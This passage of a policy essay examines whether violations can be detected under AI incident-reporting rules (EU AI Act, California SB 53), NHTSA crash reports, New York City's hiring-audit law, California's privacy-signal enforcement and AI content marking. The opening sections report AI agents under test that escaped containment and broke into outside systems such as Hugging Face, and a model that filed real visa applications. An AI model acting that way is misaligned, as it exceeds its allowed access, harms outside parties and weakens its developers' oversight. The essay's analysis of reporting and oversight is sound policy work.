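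A reporting duty on developers also misses agents that run on models anyone can download. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers, who showed in June 2026 that such models could power a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself between devices. The company that built the model would receive no alert, because the worm would run on other people's machines.

### Whether the AI Act covered these events

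OpenAI filed a report on the Hugging Face incident, but it may not have been required to. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta find it arguable that even this incident fell outside the Act's definition of a reportable incident, because the attack did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property.

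Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. This supports Bastians and Herbosch, as does the Code's five-day deadline for reporting such breaches. But the guidelines are not binding. OpenAI has signed the Code, but a voluntary code cannot expand the Act's definition of a serious incident.

Because the definition focuses on consequences, whether a developer must report also depends on luck. An agent that escapes from a test and shuts down a power station clearly causes a serious incident. If the same agent escapes in the same way but reaches an unimportant server, the developer may not have to report it, even though the AI Office would learn just as much about the failure of containment.

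Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers tests. It exempts the "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but not testing in the real world. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this exemption applies when a model leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. A developer can argue that real-world testing means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that it never planned one. The AI Office can reply that a test is no longer confined to the laboratory once an agent enters someone else's network.

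The Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more cautious. He described the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and said that experts disagree about how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

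The facts of the Hugging Face case help the Commission here. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal one that it never released. But it would be odd if a provider could avoid the duty for a released model by running it alongside an unreleased one.

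The case for a duty to report the Hugging Face incident seems fairly good if a break-in counts as serious harm. It would be much weaker if only unreleased models had been involved. This distinction matters because developers usually have more capable models in their laboratories than on the market, and may test them with fewer safeguards.

### Why California's law did not apply

California officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no incident had yet clearly met it.

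Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the definition of a reportable incident to show why some incidents fall outside it. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires no harm, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

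OpenAI's agents bypassed the restrictions on them, but it is debatable whether they were deceptive or simply used every available means to complete the task. The condition about evaluations was arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability inside a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. An attack with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than a disaster that kills 50 people.

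One objection to SB 53's reporting rule is that it gets the order wrong. A report is supposed to give the authorities a reason to investigate, and it takes an investigation to find out whether an agent deceived its developer or revealed a greater risk. Under SB 53, the developer must answer these questions before it knows whether it owes a report. Even then, the law requires little more than the date and a brief summary.

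A simpler trigger for reporting would avoid much of this. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a report when an event is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or reveals a security failure. Kara, who wrote GovAI's brief, recommends including near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. He also wants developers to preserve specified data and make their agents easier to identify. That would help a company like Hugging Face, which could see that an agent was attacking it but not whose agent it was.

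A wider duty would produce more reports, many of them trivial. Arnold and Llerena reply that the existing reports require so little work that the law can cover more events, with slower deadlines for those that need no emergency response. This seems reasonable for a large developer. The harder problem is that the company's own staff would still decide whether an event was "unexpected". A rule based on a plain fact, such as an agent entering an outside system without permission, would leave them less to interpret.

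OpenAI called for a stronger law on 21 August, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of new models during training and evaluation, so that developers notice when a model breaks into a computer system or accesses confidential information. It also asked for stricter cybersecurity. One expert suspected that these costly requirements would help OpenAI keep its lead over smaller competitors. The expert may be right, but the proposal still addresses a weakness, since OpenAI had not noticed its own agents' attack until the victim announced it.

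According to Fischer and Presta, no federal law in the United States clearly requires developers to report AI incidents, but the White House has started to demand such reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website instead of a practice copy. Anthropic had itself reported this to the government. The White House's AI task force then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents the day after that appointment.

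### The AI Office's information requests

The AI Office can request information from a developer even if the developer has not judged an event to be serious. In its first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, it asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55, as Mätzler reports. According to Soares, the requests covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and the monitoring of models after release.

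Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, gave more detail on 9 October, saying that one topic was whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether the requests were part of the August round or came later. By early December, they had not led to formal proceedings.

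The dispute about the definition of a serious incident matters less for such requests, because they can cover other incidents too. The Commission could, for example, ask a provider to list every time since January that an agent under test contacted a system outside the test environment. The provider would then have to disclose even events that its lawyers had considered too minor to report. The list would still omit anything the provider's monitoring had missed, but a provider that deliberately left events out would risk a fine for a false answer.

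### What crash reports have that AI reports lack

The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has run a similar system for longer. In June 2021, it ordered companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious, involving, for example, a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed airbag or a collision with a pedestrian. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting these crashes from one day to five.

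Lawyers have little to interpret in these triggers, because an airbag has either deployed or not. More importantly, a crash on a public road leaves evidence outside the company. The police may write a report, an injured person may hire a lawyer, and a passer-by may film the scene. NHTSA also publishes data from the companies' reports, so journalists can check whether a crash they know about is included.

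A crash involving Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how this evidence can expose a false report. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. The omission was unlikely to stay hidden, because the woman survived, firefighters had freed her from under the car, and the vehicle's cameras had recorded everything.

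In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The fines were modest, but California had already suspended the company's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. A company that needs a permit to operate risks much more than a fine when an authority stops trusting its reports.

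NHTSA can also detect late reports. In August 2025, it opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had submitted many of its reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The date of a crash is easy to establish, so the delays were visible in the reports. To determine whether a report of an AI incident was late, the authority would have to establish when the developer became aware of the incident, which usually requires the developer's internal messages.

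Outside records even make it possible to estimate how many reports are missing. Suppose the police know of 50 crashes involving a company's vehicles, the company has filed 180 reports, and 45 crashes appear in both sets. The company has then reported 45 of the 50 crashes that the police know about, or 90%. If it reports other crashes at the same rate, the total is

total crashes ≈ company reports × police records / crashes in both = 180 × 50 / 45 = 200,

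so about 20 reports are missing. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is probably too low here, because serious crashes are more likely both to involve the police and to be reported by the company.

Crash reporting still depends partly on what companies can detect. In NHTSA's first published data on driver assistance, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes. The agency warned against using such figures to compare manufacturers, partly because they learn of crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers learn of crashes only when someone complains. A manufacturer with less complete crash data can therefore appear safer, as developer B did in the earlier example.

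Outside records of AI incidents are much thinner. Outsiders noticed three of the OpenAI events described above, at Hugging Face, RubyGems and the German wiki. The AI Office received a formal report on one of them, or on two if The Next Web is right about the wiki. Three events are too few for an estimate, and OpenAI may not have been required to report all of them. All three also left traces on somebody else's website or servers. If an agent escapes from its test environment but stays inside its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it.

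## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

A person unfairly rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144 of 2021. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023.

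### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a candidate for a job or promotion a score, a rank or some other simple rating. The rating must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations in which DCWP considers this to be the case:

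- the employer relies on the rating alone
- the employer gives the rating more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the rating to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates in the city that it uses the tool. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool evaluates and explain how to request a different process. The employer can refuse that request unless another law, such as a disability law, requires an alternative.

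Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate.

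Suppose a tool screens 900 applicants and decides who gets an interview. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 250 | 70 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 150 | 33 | 22% | 0.73 |

Auditors must report ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Here, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.92 compared with men, and Black applicants have a ratio of 0.82 compared with white applicants, so the low figure for Black women appears only in the combined table.

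American employers usually compare such figures with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows the employer in the example to keep using its tool as long as it publishes the 0.73. A rejected applicant could still use that number in a discrimination lawsuit.

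A good ratio is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. Employers may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that the published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, most of them for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

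Averages can hide discrimination too. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study's finding that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. This could happen if a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The lower selection rate would be 0.6 times the higher one in each field, but across both fields the tool would select 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.0.

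### The search for audits on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues tested whether an ordinary job seeker could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

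Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. At the time, 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City, and of these, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The sample came mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates and from large providers of internships, so it offers little evidence about shops or restaurants. The researchers drew the sample from a pool to which they had added employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. The share of employers with a posted audit, about 5%, is therefore probably higher than in a purely random sample of similar companies.

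### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The researchers explicitly reject the conclusion that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use a covered tool, might have posted the audit where the students did not find it, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also never have heard of the law, or have received a bad result and decided to hide it. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but it is impossible to tell which from their websites.

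Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance, because nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers.

Even someone who knew which software an employer uses could not tell from that alone whether the employer needs an audit. Companies that set up the same tool identically need an audit if they give its score more weight than anything else, but not if they treat it as one minor factor among several. As with AI incident reports, the company itself decides whether the duty applies. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

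An employer with a bad audit also has a reason not to publish it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Nearly all tools may be that good, but people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed its audit, which contained ratios below 0.8, before the Cornell study began.

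Such an employer would create evidence for a lawsuit by publishing its audit, and risks a fine for not publishing only if somebody notices. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That settlement is less than a year of fines at the city's maximum rate, but an employer that does not expect an inspection may still fear a lawsuit more than the fines.

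### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and received only two in two years according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. To complain, a job seeker would have to suspect that software had rejected her, work out whether the law covered it, and find the right office. The auditors called the city's 311 hotline 12 times to test the last step. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), only three calls reached the right place. The hotline sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer.

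DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality and data of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors and the way the companies had posted the results (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The violations are only potential because nobody has investigated them fully. Still, the gap suggests that DCWP's reviewers missed a lot, which is plausible because they had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

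DCWP had taken the 32 companies from Cornell's and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. Those lists could not have included an employer that had ignored the law completely, so DCWP inspected only companies that had already disclosed that they used such tools.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner of DCWP, told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law and was taking an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

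In its reply to the Comptroller, DCWP cited its limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That defence is weak because the agency had hardly looked for such evidence. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and technical help in judging the audits. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also refused to investigate every potential violation the auditors had found, though it said it might review some.

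Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller's auditors later concluded that DCWP has this power but rarely uses it.

### New leadership in 2026

In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner. The agency soon became much more aggressive, but bias audits were not among its early priorities. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes those priorities in April as hidden fees, subscriptions, pay for delivery workers and employment agencies that charge job seekers illegal fees. DCWP won more than $2.2 million in penalties from one such employment agency.

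The agency's capacity has since grown. Levine called the mayor's budget the largest investment in consumer and worker rights in DCWP's history, according to Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and listed algorithmic decision-making among its areas of focus. The law firm advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees in *Local Law 25 of 2026*. These changes make enforcement more likely, and make it harder for DCWP to cite limited resources as a reason not to search for violations.

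*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut borrowed parts of New York's framework for a law that takes effect in October 2027, but that this law requires notices instead of audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, and it also requires notice. The Illinois rule applies whether or not the employer gave the software more weight than other criteria. But a rejected applicant still has to find out that AI was involved, and the state has postponed its detailed rules on notices.

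### A narrow law or widespread evasion?

Employers and software vendors can argue that few audits are online because the law covers few tools. Much hiring software only schedules interviews or summarises CVs. Wright and colleagues found no vendor whose tool completely replaces human discretion, so coverage usually depends on how much a recruiter relies on the tool's score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

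Some employers may also have stopped using the tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had reacted similarly. Giving up the tools would be a lawful way to avoid an audit, and arguably a success for the law.

This argument seems right for at least some employers, but the 23 answers are weak support for it because an employer that was evading the law was unlikely to admit it to researchers. On the other hand, the audit firms' accounts of withheld results show that evasion happens but not how common it is, and the firms would profit from stricter enforcement.

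The audit firms' records would help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the firms had audited 200 covered tools for employers in the city and only 120 of the results were online, the other 80 would need an explanation. Vendors' customer lists would show which employers have a tool but no published audit, and those employers' hiring records could show how they use it. If a company says its recruiters treat the score as a minor factor, but they never opened the applications of 95% of candidates who scored below 40, the score alone evidently decided those cases. The company's account would be credible if the recruiters read most applications and often invited people with low scores. Agreement between scores and decisions alone would not refute it, since a recruiter and a tool may both favour the same experience.

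DCWP could also estimate how common evasion is by inspecting a random sample of employers that have posted nothing. If 3% of them were breaking the law, a sample of 100 would include at least one violator about 95% of the time. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the law is narrow and that most of these employers comply.

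## Privacy signals and AI labels that outsiders can test

California's privacy regulator can visit a website to test whether it obeys the state's rule on privacy signals, whereas New York City would have to see employers' hiring records to find out which ones evade its audit law.

These signals concern online tracking. When someone opens a shop's website, the page usually makes the browser contact other companies, such as advertising networks. Each company can store a cookie, a small file with an identifying number, and read it again when the browser visits another site that works with that company. Many sites also contain a pixel, a piece of code that reports what the visitor does. Advertising companies use cookies and pixels to combine visits to many sites into one profile.

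### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, let people object to this tracking through a browser setting that added the line `DNT: 1` to every request the browser sent. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted the signal, but no law ever required websites to honor it.

California's law on the Do Not Track signal only requires websites to disclose in their privacy policies how they respond to it, so a site can comply by writing that it does not respond at all. Chrome still had a Do Not Track setting in July 2026, as Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) showed in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, a set of presentations to the regulator's board.

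In an earlier system, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), websites described their data practices in a machine-readable format that browsers could act on. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes the failure of both P3P and Do Not Track to a lack of enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, says that P3P was too complex, but complexity cannot explain the failure of Do Not Track, which consisted of a single digit.

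### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is technically almost the same as Do Not Track. The browser adds this line to its requests:

```
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The only valid value is 1. A server must treat any other value as if the line were missing, so users can object through the signal but not consent. Scripts on the page can read the same preference from the browser property `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`.

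GPC differs from Do Not Track mainly in its legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave people the right to stop businesses from selling or sharing their personal information, and "sharing" includes passing it on for advertising based on activity across different sites, even without payment. Researchers, browser makers, publishers and campaigners designed GPC in 2020 to let people exercise this right. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026) contains the current rule, which requires businesses that sell or share personal information to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. The opt-out covers the browser or device and any profile associated with it, even one without a name.

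California has required this since January 2021. Several compliance trackers count twelve American states with a similar duty, though Rijo notes that other counts are lower because some states have not finished their rules.

GPC also solves a timing problem. Many websites rely on a cookie banner to record a visitor's choice, but a page loads its parts one after another, and an advertising company's code may collect the visitor's data and pass it on before the banner's software runs. Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who presented to the board, pointed out that the GPC signal is available from the first request. A site therefore cannot use loading order as an excuse for ignoring the signal.

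### How to test a website

Suppose a regulator wants to test whether an online shop responds to a privacy signal. A technologist opens the shop's website from a Californian internet address in a browser with no stored cookies, first with the signal off and then with it on, and records the network traffic each time. If the browser contacts 40 advertising companies with the signal off and none with it on, the shop has evidently responded.

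If the browser still contacts all 40, the technologist has to look at what it sends them and what comes back. Wilson lists three ways for a site to comply: loading no advertising code, loading the code without passing on personal data, or passing on the data with an instruction that restricts its use. A request to an advertising company can therefore be lawful, but one that carries an identifying number and no restriction is strong evidence of a violation.

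The reply can also be evidence. In simplified form, the traffic between a browser and one of Google's advertising servers may look like this:

```
request:   Sec-GPC: 1
reply:     Set-Cookie: IDE=...
```

A tester can set a browser to send the Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal, which opts the user out of the sale and sharing of data, and check whether the server still sets an advertising cookie. The test costs little to run, and a company that disputes the result can repeat it. Automated browsers can run it on thousands of sites because the draft GPC standard includes commands for switching the signal on and off.

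A website might recognise an automated browser and behave better than it does towards real visitors. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the tests. Testers can guard against this by using an ordinary browser and a home internet connection.

### What the measurements found

In March 2026, the privacy analysis company webXray tested a privacy opt-out signal by visiting 7,634 popular websites from a home connection in California, once with the signal and once without. According to PPC Land's *Audit finds Google, Meta and Microsoft set ad cookies*, 4,170 of the sites, or 55%, set advertising cookies despite the signal.

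webXray also calculated a failure rate for each advertising company:

failure rate = advertising cookies set with the signal on / advertising cookies set with it off.

The rate was 86% for Google, 69% for Meta and 50% for Microsoft. A rate of 86% means the number of Google's advertising cookies fell by only 14% when the browser sent the signal. Advertisements change from one visit to the next, so a single pair of scans can differ by chance. These differences should mostly even out over thousands of sites, but a case against one site would need several scans.

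All three companies disputed the findings. Google told The Markup that the audit misunderstood how its products work (*Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds*, 2026). Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes and may set them even when it receives the signal.

These objections have some force, because California's law restricts selling and sharing data, not setting cookies. Google says in its documentation that it responds to the signal by showing only non-personalised advertisements. If so, setting a cookie with an advertising name may not be a violation. Outsiders cannot tell from network traffic what Google does with the cookie. webXray also sells privacy analysis, though its founder, Tim Libert, used to lead Google's work on cookie compliance and should know how Google's cookies work.

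The evidence about Meta's pixel is harder to dismiss because Meta publishes the code that it asks websites to install, and webXray found that the code never checks for the GPC signal. Meta called the audit "a marketing ploy" and said that GPC restricts only certain uses of data. But a website that installs the code unchanged will send data about a visitor to Meta even if the visitor's browser sends the signal.

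Many companies buy software to manage visitors' choices, but webXray found that products from all 11 vendors it evaluated failed to block advertising cookies on at least some sites. One product failed 91% of the time. A company can therefore break the rule without knowing it, though it could run the test and find the problem as easily as the regulator could.

To measure compliance with privacy opt-outs, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites’ Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, repeatedly visited 11,708 sites and read the values each site stores to record a visitor's privacy choice. These values show whether a site registered the opt-out, but a site can store the correct value and still send data to advertisers. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* concludes from such studies that compliance is improving steadily but slowly.

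Websites' own statements are less reliable than either measurement. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), a study of American banks, found six websites that displayed a message that they had honoured the GPC signal, although the researchers' software found no evidence that they had. Even counting these six as compliant, the researchers found only 64 sites that respected GPC. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to display whether they have processed the signal. Visitors can easily notice when a site displays no such message, but they need a recording of the traffic to check whether a positive message is plausible.

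### Fines from Sephora to Hertz

California's Attorney General brought the first major case in 2022, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora. The California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, has since become the more active enforcer. The table lists cases that involved a company's handling of GPC or similar signals.

| Company | Date | Enforcer | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | Attorney General | $1.2 million |
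| Healthline | July 2025 | Attorney General | $1.55 million |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | CalPrivacy | $1.35 million |
| Disney | February 2026 | Attorney General | $2.75 million |
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | CalPrivacy | $1.1 million |
| FedEx | November 2026 | CalPrivacy | $2.975 million |
| Polaris | November 2026 | CalPrivacy | $910,986 |
| Hertz | November 2026 | CalPrivacy | $1.55 million |

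Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million because its app offered no way to opt out, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview* (2026).

The case against Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, shows how precise the evidence can be. The company's website had a "Decline All" button for people who did not want targeted advertising. According to *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026), the regulator observed that clicking this button triggered a Meta pixel, which passed on the visitor's personal information. A tester would have had to be recording at the time of the click to detect this.

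CalPrivacy counted each transfer of data as a separate violation. Some of Polaris's trackers directed the browser to one advertising company, whose code then sent data to several others, so the regulator found at least five violations per affected visit. At the basic maximum of $2,500 per violation, 1,000 such visits could in theory cost a company $12.5 million. The actual fine was far lower, but under this method the possible penalty grows with the number of people whose opt-outs a company ignores.

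FedEx said it did not sell or share personal information, although it took part in advertising based on people's activity across sites. According to CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), the company also failed to honour opt-out signals, and its cookie controls did not work properly. The training-data summaries that the AI Act requires can also be false, but outsiders cannot disprove them by opening a website.

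Hertz must test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and mobile devices, and review every new tracker before adding it. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) explains that the clothing retailer Filson paid only $217,987 because it could not afford a multi-million-dollar fine. But the order also requires Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies. Anyone who visits Filson's website can check whether it is following at least part of the order.

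Still, few companies have paid. The eight fines in the table add up to about $13.4 million over more than four years. Spread over the 4,170 sites that webXray found setting advertising cookies despite the signal, this comes to about $3,200 per site. The figure is crude, because some of those sites may not have broken the law and others may yet face a fine. But it suggests that easy detection is not enough for deterrence. Someone is almost certain to notice a violation here, so the expected penalty is now low mainly because authorities seldom act.

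CalPrivacy employs technologists who help investigate these cases. In September 2025, it announced a joint sweep with the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*. Sending letters to many companies at once costs much less than suing each one, and the companies can test their own sites before the regulator does.

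On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a formal consultation on amendments that would name GPC as a valid signal and require businesses to honour it before they load trackers used for selling or sharing data. The second requirement would leave less room to argue about when a business must act on the signal.

From January 2027, AB 566, also called the Opt Me Out Act, will require browser makers to offer users in California a setting that sends an opt-out signal. In *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025), The Markup expects the law to help people across the country. Browsers do not have to switch the setting on by default, and many people will probably leave it off, as the low opt-out rates on website platforms where owners must act suggest. But a site that ignores the signal commits more violations with each additional user who switches it on.

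### A deletion list for data brokers

California has also built the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a person ask all registered data brokers to delete their information with a single request. Data brokers are companies that trade in information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Without DROP, a person would have to find hundreds of brokers and write to each one. Brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026, and must check for new ones at least every 45 days.

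That summer, the law firm Paul, Weiss reported that people had filed more than 475,000 requests through the platform. By November, CalPrivacy had brought 17 enforcement actions in its campaign against unregistered brokers. SalesIntel, which offers more than 200 million professional contacts, paid $36,400 for registering late, and Cybba paid $52,400 for not registering.

A missing registration is easy to prove. The regulator can find a broker's sales website, search for its name in the public registry and calculate the fine at $200 per day of delay. Outsiders could also see that LocateSmarter demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out. The company paid $116,490 for that and for registering late, according to CalPrivacy (2026).

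It is much harder to observe whether a registered broker deletes data. CalPrivacy could plant records of invented people with a broker, submit deletion requests for them and later try to buy the data. If the broker sold one of these records after the deletion deadline, that would be excellent evidence of a violation. But the test would not detect a broker that stopped selling a record without deleting it.

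California enforces registration without seeing a data broker's records, but it needs those records to check whether the broker has deleted data. The Delete Act therefore requires independent audits of data brokers from 2028. In August 2026, CalPrivacy's board voted to start formal rulemaking on what the audits must include (Alston & Bird, 2026).

### The registry that the FTC refused to create

In 2003, the US Congress asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, to plan a do-not-email registry. This seemed an obvious next step, since the FTC had just opened its do-not-call registry and people hated spam at least as much as telemarketing.

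The FTC advised against creating a national do-not-email registry in June 2004. Senders could put almost any address in the "From" line, and spammers often sent their messages through other people's hijacked computers. People on the registry could easily have noticed violations, since the messages would have arrived in their inboxes, but the FTC usually could not have found out who had sent them. Spammers who got hold of the registry would also have had a list of working email addresses.

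The FTC proposed developing a way to authenticate senders before reconsidering the registry. Industry developed standards that let a receiving server check whether a message comes from the domain it names, but they spread slowly, and Google and Yahoo only started requiring them from bulk senders in 2024. The FTC never created the registry.

The refusal seems right, because the registry could have increased spam while punishing few spammers. But the new standards do not identify every sender, because they authenticate a domain, and a spammer can register a new one for a few dollars. They have been more useful to email providers, which can block or filter a suspicious domain without knowing who owns it.

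GPC avoids this problem because the tester chooses which website to visit. The company that runs the site generally wants customers to know its name, and the recorded traffic shows which advertising companies the page contacts. Spam and many of the images people see on social media arrive without reliable information about who they came from.

### Machine-readable marks under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or manipulate. The marks must be machine-readable, so that software can detect that the content comes from AI, and as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt.

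The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that publish deepfakes had no such grace period and have had to label them visibly since August. The maximum fine is the same as for general-purpose models.

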